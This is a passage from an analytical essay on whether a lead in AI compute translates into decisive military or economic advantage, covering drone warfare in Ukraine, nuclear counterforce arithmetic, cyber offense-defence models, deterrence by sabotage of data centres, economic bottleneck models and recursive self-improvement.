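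Biddle applied it to Ukraine in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half of their starting tanks in the first 18 months of the war, but Germany lost 113% of its starting tanks in 1943 alone. Heavy losses therefore don't by themselves show that drones and guided missiles have made the tank obsolete, as many had concluded. Biddle estimates that Ukrainian artillery and drones inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds fired, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, which is a steady improvement rather than a leap. He attributes this to adaptation, since Russia jammed the satellite signals that guided American-supplied rockets, and soldiers on both sides spread out, dug in and hid.

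Some of this evidence is now out of date. Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, but ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* attributes 80% of casualties to drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine together meet the criteria for a "revolution in military affairs", a structural shift in warfare.

Even if Carnegie is right, a revolution in how armies fight doesn't have to favour either side. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Michael Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War once both sides had it, together with barbed wire. Both armies in Ukraine have drones, so the war there is weak evidence about what an army could do if it alone had them.

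In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that who benefits from a new technology depends on adoption capacity: a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to the battleship that it wanted carriers mainly for spotter planes. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

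Horowitz also asks how long the first adopter stays ahead. Expensive hardware with only military uses, such as stealth aircraft, spreads slowly, while technology with a commercial market spreads fast, as railways did in the nineteenth century. AI could spread slowly or fast, because training a model takes expensive hardware, but the finished model is software that anyone can copy. If most countries can't afford the compute for the best military systems, those that can will keep their advantage for longer. On this view, a compute lead matters most for military systems that rivals can't buy, copy or steal.

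### The lead in the laboratory and the lead in the field

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army makes a stronger case for adoption in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, arguing that the advantage goes to whoever puts new AI ideas into service fastest. He writes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because the materials are scarce. By contrast, new ideas in AI spread within months or even weeks, through published papers, downloadable models and researchers who change jobs.

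A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. If $T_L$ and $T_F$ are the months that the leader's and follower's forces take to put a new model into service, then

$$\text{lead in the field} = \text{capability lag} + T_F - T_L$$

Suppose the follower's laboratories are seven months behind the leader's, but its army needs only nine months to put a model into service, while the leader's army needs 18. The leader's advantage in the field is then 7 + 9 − 18, or minus two months, so its soldiers fight with older AI than the follower's even though its laboratories are ahead.

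Dotterrer probably exaggerates how freely AI ideas spread. He writes that leading laboratories publish detailed technical reports, but several now keep their best methods secret. He also estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by only three months. His conclusion doesn't depend on ideas spreading that fast, though, because slow procurement can use up a lead of seven or even 12 months.

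He also warns that ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to distant data centres, especially when an enemy is jamming it, and can then run only the models that fit on their own hardware. A country with ten times its rival's data-centre capacity could therefore have no lead in the computers aboard its drones.

The US Defense Department has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Dotterrer doubts that the forces have the people to do it. Officers who go through the army's four-year programme for AI specialists are less likely to be promoted than their peers, because they miss the assignments that promotion boards look for. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise describes the American problem in military AI as institutional rather than technological.

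### Wonder weapons and faster adoption

All the weapons in this history took large organisations years to absorb. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might produce an exception. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd and lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as the first problem. By artificial general intelligence he means AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental work. His example of a wonder weapon is software so good at finding and exploiting flaws that one surprise attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back through its own computers.

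If such a weapon existed, adoption capacity would matter much less. A small agency could use it without retraining an army, and it would only have to work once. In 1945 one specialised American bomber group dropped both atomic bombs while the rest of the armed forces carried on as before.

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz says that anyone waiting for the AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon or the stealth bomber is missing the point, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. According to *Engines of Power*, such technologies change armed forces late and across many activities, partly by making the economy behind them more productive. Mitre largely agrees about the usual pattern. In discussing his second problem, a broad shift in military power, he says that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. They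 disagree about whether AI could also produce a rare exception, and the history of other technologies can't settle that.

Another argument is that AI could change the pattern by speeding up its own adoption. Mitre asks his listeners to imagine a laboratory that can produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Much of the work for which Dotterrer finds too few people is programming: fitting a general model to a particular radar, testing it, and rewriting the software around it. Earlier inventions, such as the aircraft carrier, could not help with their own adoption in this way.

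The size of this effect depends on what slows adoption. Suppose a new system takes 24 months to reach the troops, and half of that is software work. If AI does the software work ten times as fast, the total falls only to 13.2 months, because the other half takes as long as before. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* finds that AI already plays a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but predicts more difficulty with autonomous machines such as drones. AI can't easily speed up live-fire tests or change which officers get promoted. Generals also have to trust the system, and Horowitz notes that trust depends partly on whether they can predict and explain what it does.

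Still, if AI shortens adoption on both sides, the technical lead matters more. In the example above, cutting both armies' adoption delays by two-thirds, to six months and three months, turns a two-month deficit in the field into a four-month lead.

### Ten submarines

To dominate nuclear-armed rivals, a state has to deal with their ability to retaliate. A disarming first strike is a strict threshold task because it fails if even a few weapons survive.

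Suppose the follower keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and the leader must find and destroy all of them at nearly the same time. If the leader has a probability $p$ of finding and destroying each submarine, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all ten is $p^{10}$.

| Success rate on each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
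| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

An improvement from 90% to 99% turns the strike from a probable failure into a probable success, though the same gain on a benchmark would look like a small step towards saturation. This is the best illustration of how a small technical gain might upset the military balance, but three complications weaken it.

The attempts would not be independent. If the leader tracks every submarine with the same sensors and software, one flaw could spoil all ten attempts. In the extreme case, the method works on every submarine 90% of the time and on none of them the other 10%. The chance of complete success then rises from 35% to 90%, but when the strike fails, all ten submarines survive instead of one or two. The attacker can't measure this risk properly, because it can't rehearse a full surprise attack on a real enemy's fleet. A 99% tracking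 success rate in peacetime exercises is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a day when every submarine is trying something new.

The follower will also respond, perhaps by running its submarines more quietly, sending out decoys or building more submarines. If the leader has a 99% chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all of them is 90% when there are ten and 82% when there are twenty. The leader must also keep track of each submarine and sink it. If finding, tracking and sinking each have a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten falls to 74%. If the follower also has missiles on trucks or in silos, the leader has to destroy those as well.

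Missing even one submarine could also be disastrous, because it can carry dozens of nuclear warheads. A 90% chance of success against the whole fleet would be excellent in almost any other military operation, but here it leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing many cities. To cut that risk to one in a hundred, the leader would need to raise its success rate on each submarine from 99% to 99.9%, a tenfold reduction in errors. If tenfold compute only halves the error rate, as in the earlier illustration of long tasks, this takes roughly 2,000 times the compute. This estimate assumes that compute limits the search, but the limit may instead be how far sound carries in seawater or how many sensors the leader has in the ocean.

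### Are nuclear forces becoming easier to find?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is already making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes three ways states protect their arsenals: putting missiles in reinforced silos, hiding them, and having many of them.

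The clearest change is in how vulnerable silos are. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate as many as 200 silos. By the arithmetic used for the submarines, the chance of destroying all 200 would be 13% with two warheads per silo and 82% with three. Most of the improvement since 1985 came from better guidance and navigation, long before the current AI models existed.

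AI might matter more by making weapons harder to hide. American-led forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then, satellites, drones and ground sensors have multiplied, and computers can sort through what they collect. A paper published by NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, describes using AI to search for mobile launchers and autonomous craft to hunt for submarines. Even without such tools, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press.

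In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. The objection is serious, but it concerns only the American fleet. According to a letter defending the counterforce argument, published by the American Physical Society, Russian and Chinese submarines face a greater problem than American ones. Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep arsenals that can survive an attack, while weaker countries with small arsenals struggle to do so. A technological lead would therefore threaten North Korea long before it threatened Russia.

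In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that AI could help find submarines and mobile launchers, but doubt that it would make any government confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. The evidence so far seems to support their doubt. Better sensors and analysis improve the odds of finding each target, but a government considering a strike needs to be nearly certain of finding them all at once, and its opponent may be using AI to hide them. There is less reason for doubt when the opponent's arsenal is small, and even less when the leader considering the strike is willing to gamble.

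### Who finds the flaw first?

Even if a model can break into well-protected networks, as GPT-6 Astra did in the British tests, its owner still needs access to the target to use it as a cyber weapon. An enemy's missile controls may have no internet connection and may run software that no outsider has seen. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, appears to have reached its offline target on infected memory sticks, after its makers had learned in detail how the plant worked. More compute helps an attacker analyse the target's software only after the attacker has stolen it, though a model might help with the theft too.

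The timing of a cyberattack matters as much. An army that has found a way into an enemy's systems may lose it at the next software update, and using it shows the enemy which flaw to repair. Most damage from cyberattacks is temporary, so a country that disables an enemy's air defences for an hour gains something lasting only if it has aircraft ready to exploit that hour.

Defenders may also have used the same AI model first. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws to study what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. On land, for example, when both armies are tiny, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can slip through, but a large enough army can guard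 the whole border.

A small model in the same spirit shows why this happens with software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability $a$, and the defender finds and repairs each one with probability $d$. The attacker needs a single flaw that it has found and the defender has not, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$S = 1 - \big(1 - a(1-d)\big)^{10}$$

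The middle column of the table gives the result when both sides search equally hard. In the last column, the attacker searches twice as hard as the defender, so $1-a = (1-d)^2$.

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Attack succeeds, equal effort | Attack succeeds, attacker makes double effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 61.1% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
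| 99% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, and extra effort helps the attacker. Once the defender finds nearly all the flaws, a twofold lead helps the defender much more than the attacker, who gains almost nothing from it. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender, with twice the effort, finds 99%, the attack succeeds only 9% of the time.

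An attacker would gain most from better AI in the period when models can find serious flaws but defenders haven't yet searched for them thoroughly. A developer can shorten that period. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that the companies with the most compute could use their models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Defenders would then have the length of the leader's head start, usually a few months, to fix them.

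Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. Suppose the defender finds 99% of the flaws but has repaired only 80% of those by the time of the attack. An attacker who has also found 99% then succeeds 90% of the time, instead of the 9.5% expected if the defender had repaired every flaw it found. Hospitals, power companies and armies all run old equipment that they can't easily update, so the speed of repairs may matter more than which side has the better AI. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of flaws, while programmers and AI systems add new ones with every release. And it may not apply to other weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that biotechnology might greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with superior AI.

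### Acting on a threshold that may not exist

A government can react to a decisive weapon before it exists. Mitre's fifth problem is instability, and he argues that what a state believes about a rival's AI could matter as much as what the AI can do. If a government thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive first-mover advantage, it may attack to prevent that, even if it is wrong.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence based on this logic. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as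 missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in something like this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities.

The decision facing the follower is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the leader soon gaining a decisive advantage, $s$ the chance that sabotage would prevent this, $L$ the loss it would suffer otherwise and $C$ the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile if

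$$p \times s \times L > C$$

Suppose the follower thinks that domination by its rival would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of working. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if the follower is at least 10% sure that the threshold is near. This calculation depends on the follower's beliefs and doesn't include the leader's actual capability.

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the scheme would hold. Both sides would recognise a nuclear launch and know roughly what would follow, but progress towards superintelligence has no such visible trigger, and a saboteur can't be confident that wrecking one data centre would stop it. In the formula, $p$ is therefore a guess and $s$ may be low. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues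 that spies might miss a real breakthrough, so that deterrence fails, or report one that hasn't happened, which could start a needless war.

Ambiguity alone doesn't defeat the proposal, since a government that doesn't know how much its rival will tolerate has a reason to stop early. But the record of public testing supports the critics on the main point. Even AISI, which had direct access to leading models, did not expect the Zero Energy result. A foreign intelligence service without that access would probably make worse judgments.

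Satellites can photograph data centres and their power stations but can't show what the models inside them can do, so a worried government may use its rival's compute to judge how close the rival is to the threshold. A leading country that greatly expands its data centres could therefore provoke an attack long before it has any AI that could protect it from one.

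## When does a compute lead become an economic advantage?

Ten times as much AI won't usually make an economy ten times as productive, because most products also need work that AI can't do. A drug company with AI chemists still has to run clinical trials, and a builder with AI architects still needs bricklayers. Such work is a bottleneck if it limits total output no matter how much everything else improves. The economic value of a compute lead depends largely on how much bottleneck work AI can take over.

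### Ten times the AI, nine per cent more output

Let $A$ be the amount of work done of the kind AI can do and $H$ the amount of all other work, with both starting at 1. A standard way to combine them, giving each equal weight, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is output and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use more of one input to make up for less of the other. Below 1, the two are poor substitutes and producers need both. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

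$$Y = \frac{2}{1/A + 1/H}$$

Raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. Raising $A$ to 100 raises output only to 1.98, and output never exceeds 2, however much AI is added. A leader with ten times its rival's $A$ therefore produces 82% more if the rival is at 1, but only 9% more if the rival is at 10.

The table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Follower's output ($A=10$) | Leader's output ($A=100$) | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
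|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 6.98 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | 9.18 |

There are two ways to reach the bottom row. Customers might accept one kind of work in place of the other, but this is rare, since a better blueprint doesn't replace a wall. Or AI might learn to do both kinds, for example by using robots to build the wall, which is still needed. If the follower can then divide its 10 units of AI and 1 unit of other work freely between the two jobs, it puts 5.5 units into each and produces 5.5.

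### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole American economy. In their model, people or machines can do each task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", hold back everything else.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Economists have mostly measured a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour, and the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put it between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, the capital-labour elasticity is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because it also reflects firms moving tasks from people to machines.

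The history of computers supports a low elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as we would expect if computing became abundant while the work around it stayed scarce. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, AI's share of income falls from 50% to 9% when $A$ rises to 10, and to 1% when $A$ reaches 100.

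Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share $s$ of the economy, output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take all the work people do at computers to be a third of GDP. Making that work unlimited and free would raise GDP by under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. A country whose compute lead gave it unlimited AI office workers would gain no more than this, even if its rival had none, until AI spread to other work or sped up invention.

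Past growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is shaky because they had to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". With a lower elasticity of 0.1, the figure drops to 57%, which is still more than half. A leader in compute therefore gains more when its AI learns to do new kinds of work than when it runs more copies of AI that does the old kind.

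### How soon will the last tasks go?

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on whether any tasks remain that only people can do. If AI could never do 5% of tasks but were infinitely good at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. The explosion arrives around 2060 when Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve across the whole economy as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075.

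Believers in explosive growth think Jones's scenarios are far too slow. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger replying to a talk by Jones calls much of it sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

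Much of this dispute is about timing, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do everything. The tests of AI on real work described earlier partly support the economists for now, since the best models still missed requirements on most complex office projects. But those models were improving quickly, and past automation is a poor guide to a technology that might automate many kinds of work at once.

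Weak links may also make AI more useful for hurting a rival's economy than for enlarging one's own. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system, can do great damage. In the two-input example, a country at $A=10$ that loses a tenth of its other work loses 9% of its output, about as much as its rival gains from having ten times the AI.

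### From code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks in practice, because programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Non-adopters from the same period would have been a risky comparison group, because many might have been using AI privately.

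The table shows the combined effect of three generations of coding tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the programmer types, agents that write code while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
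| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, check that the changes work together and prepare each release. Demirer and his colleagues found that the pattern fits an elasticity of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. That is even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

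These results give a rough idea of what a lead in coding tools might be worth. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. If one country's programmers had all three generations of tools and another's had only autocomplete, the first country's programmers would make about twice as many commits per person but only 18% more releases.

Even those extra releases may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Overall, more new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The data can't show whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet.

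The study isn't a randomised experiment, and programmers may adopt AI just when they are about to get busier. Matching adopters with equally active programmers reduces this problem, and a check using ordinary coding tools found no similar effect. More seriously, the study counts releases without measuring how much each one improves the software. It also omits most software that companies write for their own use. The low elasticity describes a period when people still did most of the reviewing. In the study's model, an improvement late in the chain raises final output more than an equal improvement early on, so an AI that could review and release software reliably might be worth more than one that wrote code much faster.

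*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of about 160,000 developers, using a program that recognises AI-written code. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, but that AI has raised total code contributions by only 3.6%. It also finds that the American lead over other countries in using AI to write code is shrinking.

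Similarly, in surveys by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, many firms say they use AI, but far fewer report any effect on their profits.

### The same model, more copies

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country that can't build a better model than its rival may still be able to run its models at a much larger scale. He compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with one production line can make an excellent product but can't make many. Developers spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so China can produce competitive models by concentrating its chips on a few important projects. But that leaves it less compute for serving customers, running experiments and supporting a wide range of AI companies.

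Heim pictures AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. The number a country can employ depends on its compute. He says the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, though the chart in his article gives the United States 77% of total capacity and China 12%, which is closer to six to one. He expects the advantage to compound as AI workers raise productivity and the country reinvests the gains.

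He forecast that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but they remained several months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His argument still holds, because if American models are also better, the United States has an advantage in the quality of its virtual employees as well as their number.

The bottleneck example is a bigger problem for Heim's argument. With an elasticity of 0.5, a country running 100 units of AI produces 9% more than one running 10. A country running 64 units, which matches the ratio in Heim's chart, produces 8% more. If AI could do all the other work too, they would produce 9.2 and 5.9 times as much as the country running 10. The true compute ratio, whether six or ten, therefore matters much less than whether the extra virtual employees can do the scarce work. Heim's argument is strongest when companies have plenty of useful work for AI and too few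 chips to do it, as when a country in the example goes from 1 unit of AI to 10.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the bottleneck is in people and institutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with uses across the economy benefits the great power that spreads it most widely, which may not be the one that invented it or leads in its most advanced industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread new methods of machine production through many industries. A century later, Japan led in important branches of electronics but didn't overtake the United States, which had more people able to put computers to use. On this view, how many competent AI engineers a country has in its hospitals, factories and local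 government matters more than whether it has the best laboratory.

Heim and Ding both put more weight on wide use of AI than on having the best model, but they disagree about what limits wide use. In the two-input example, Heim's lead is in $A$, the amount of AI, and Ding's is in $H$, the other input. Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI and the follower has 10, but the follower has 10% more $H$ because its firms are better at reorganising around AI. The two then produce almost exactly the same amount, because the follower's 10% advantage in $H$ offsets the leader's tenfold compute lead.

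Ding's historical cases are few, and each country differed from its rivals in many ways besides its engineers. AI might also do some of the engineering that once slowed its adoption. Still, the small effect of coding tools on releases suggests that spreading AI through an economy takes much more than running more copies of it.

### A lead that feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma, examines when a lead in AI would grow rather than shrink. Economists have usually expected rivals to catch up with a new technology by copying it, hiring people who know it and investing in it. The report assumes that the leader and follower both have artificial general intelligence that can do any job a person can. It then follows three gaps between them: the quality of their AI ($\Delta x$), how widely they use it ($\Delta z$) and how much hardware they have to run it ($\Delta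 h$). Together with differences in ordinary capital, these determine the income gap ($\Delta y$).

Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year according to

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \Delta z$$
$$\Delta\dot{z} = \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z$$
$$\Delta\dot{h} = \mu \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

All the gaps are in logarithms, so zero means the two sides are equal. Each $\lambda$ measures how a gap changes on its own. Copying makes $\lambda$ negative, so the gap closes. The other coefficients describe how much one gap adds to another: $\beta$ is how much an economy improves its AI by using it, $\rho$ is how much better AI encourages wider use, and $\mu$ is how much extra income goes into hardware. When scarce hardware limits how much AI each side can use, $\Delta h$ replaces $\Delta z$ in the first equation.

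A lead can grow in three ways:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so $\lambda_x$ is positive and the quality gap widens by itself.
- In a development flywheel, using AI generates data that improves it, and better AI gets more use. This can widen the gaps even if rivals copy the technology.
- In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, improve it faster and earn still more.

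The flywheel condition, $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, is the easiest to check by hand. Suppose copying would close the quality and use gaps at 20% a year, so both $\lambda$s are −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The lead fades if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, and grows if both are 0.3, because their product is 0.09.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage lasting from 3 to 24 months. Depending on how long the advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded, 39% to 62% of the simulations reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In about a fifth, the follower caught up. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

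Those percentages depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 62.5% of the simulations assumed from the start that the quality gap would widen by itself. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were in this group. Among the roughly 1,500 simulations without that assumption, only 82, or about 5%, reached it, 80 through the hardware moat and two through the flywheel. The headline result therefore depends heavily on whether advances in AI research can speed up further advances.

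The cause of the growing gap also affects what a follower can do about it. Sytsma tried a strong package of measures to deny the leader technology and hardware once its income was five times the follower's. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Weaker action earlier generally worked better than stronger action later.

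### Does the result survive bottlenecks?

Sytsma's model treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, as in the bottom row of the first table. He states this assumption openly and argues that it follows from common definitions of artificial general intelligence. If AI can do every task, human labour is no longer a bottleneck. An appendix to *Decisive Economic Advantage* relaxes the assumption and concludes that a decisive advantage could still occur.

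The appendix works well for elasticities above 1 but not for the low values that Jones and Tonetti use. Let $D$ be the amount of AI labour compared with human labour. By Sytsma's formula, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total effective labour by $s$ per cent, where

$$s = \frac{D^{\epsilon}}{1+D^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

According to the appendix, $s$ approaches 1 as AI labour grows, so the economy eventually behaves as if AI were a perfect substitute. This holds if the elasticity $\sigma$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is −1 and $s$ equals $1/(1+D)$, which falls from 50% when $D$ is 1 to 9% when $D$ is 10 and 1% when $D$ is 100. More AI then adds less and less output, and a tenfold lead in AI use again yields about 9% more output.

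This nearly eliminates the hardware moat, which depends on extra income. Even at the model's highest reinvestment rate and slowest catch-up rate, a 9% income lead can sustain a hardware lead of only about 9%. The leader would need another way to pay for ten times as many chips.

The intelligence explosion scenario holds up better, but only because Sytsma's model assumes that technological quality multiplies the output of all labour, including human labour. An improvement in AI therefore makes a nurse more productive by the same proportion as a computer program. If better AI instead mainly helps with the tasks AI already does, an intelligence explosion faces the same bottlenecks as everything else. It would then produce an enormous income gap only after AI could do the remaining tasks or had invented machines that could.

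The follower may not be far behind by then. A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If the follower automates the same tasks seven months later and then grows along the same path, it falls much less far behind:

| Growth rate of both economies | Leader's extra income with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 1.5% |
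| 13% a year | 7% |
| 30% a year | 17% |

Even at the growth rate the blogger expects, a seven-month lead makes the leader 17% richer. That would be a large difference between two great powers, but far less than a hundredfold. If growth kept accelerating, the same seven-month lead would produce a larger gap each year. The gap could also become much larger if the follower could not automate the last tasks because it lacked the chips, energy or skills. However, Sytsma's model leaves out trade, and a follower that can buy AI services from the leader can use some of the leader's compute without owning the chips.

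## Can a small lead in AI research grow into a large one?

In Sytsma's simulations, the leader seldom became a hundred times richer than the follower unless its lead in AI also sped up its AI research. That requires a feedback loop in which AI finds better training methods, those methods produce better AI from the same chips, and the better AI improves the methods further. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause explosive growth. Feedback in the weaker sense is already happening. But a small lead grows only if the loop speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it down, and the follower can't copy the results as fast as they appear.

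### The returns parameter

Research gets harder because nobody can make the same discovery twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

The returns parameter, $r$, measures how fast such gains run out. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software efficiency includes algorithmic efficiency in training and the equivalent efficiency in running a finished model. If $r$ is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

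Now hold compute fixed and let AI do all the research. Suppose the total amount of research doubles in 12 months. Doubling it again takes twice as much work, but the software is now $2^r$ times as efficient, so the same chips do $2^r$ times as much research each month. The second doubling therefore takes

$$12 \times \frac{2}{2^r} = 12 \times 2^{1-r} \text{ months.}$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If $r$ is 1.2, the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1, and the intervals keep shrinking. In the formula, progress becomes infinitely fast within eight years, though physical limits would slow it before then. If $r$ is 0.8, the second and third doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months, so progress continues but slows.

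### Two laboratories, six months apart
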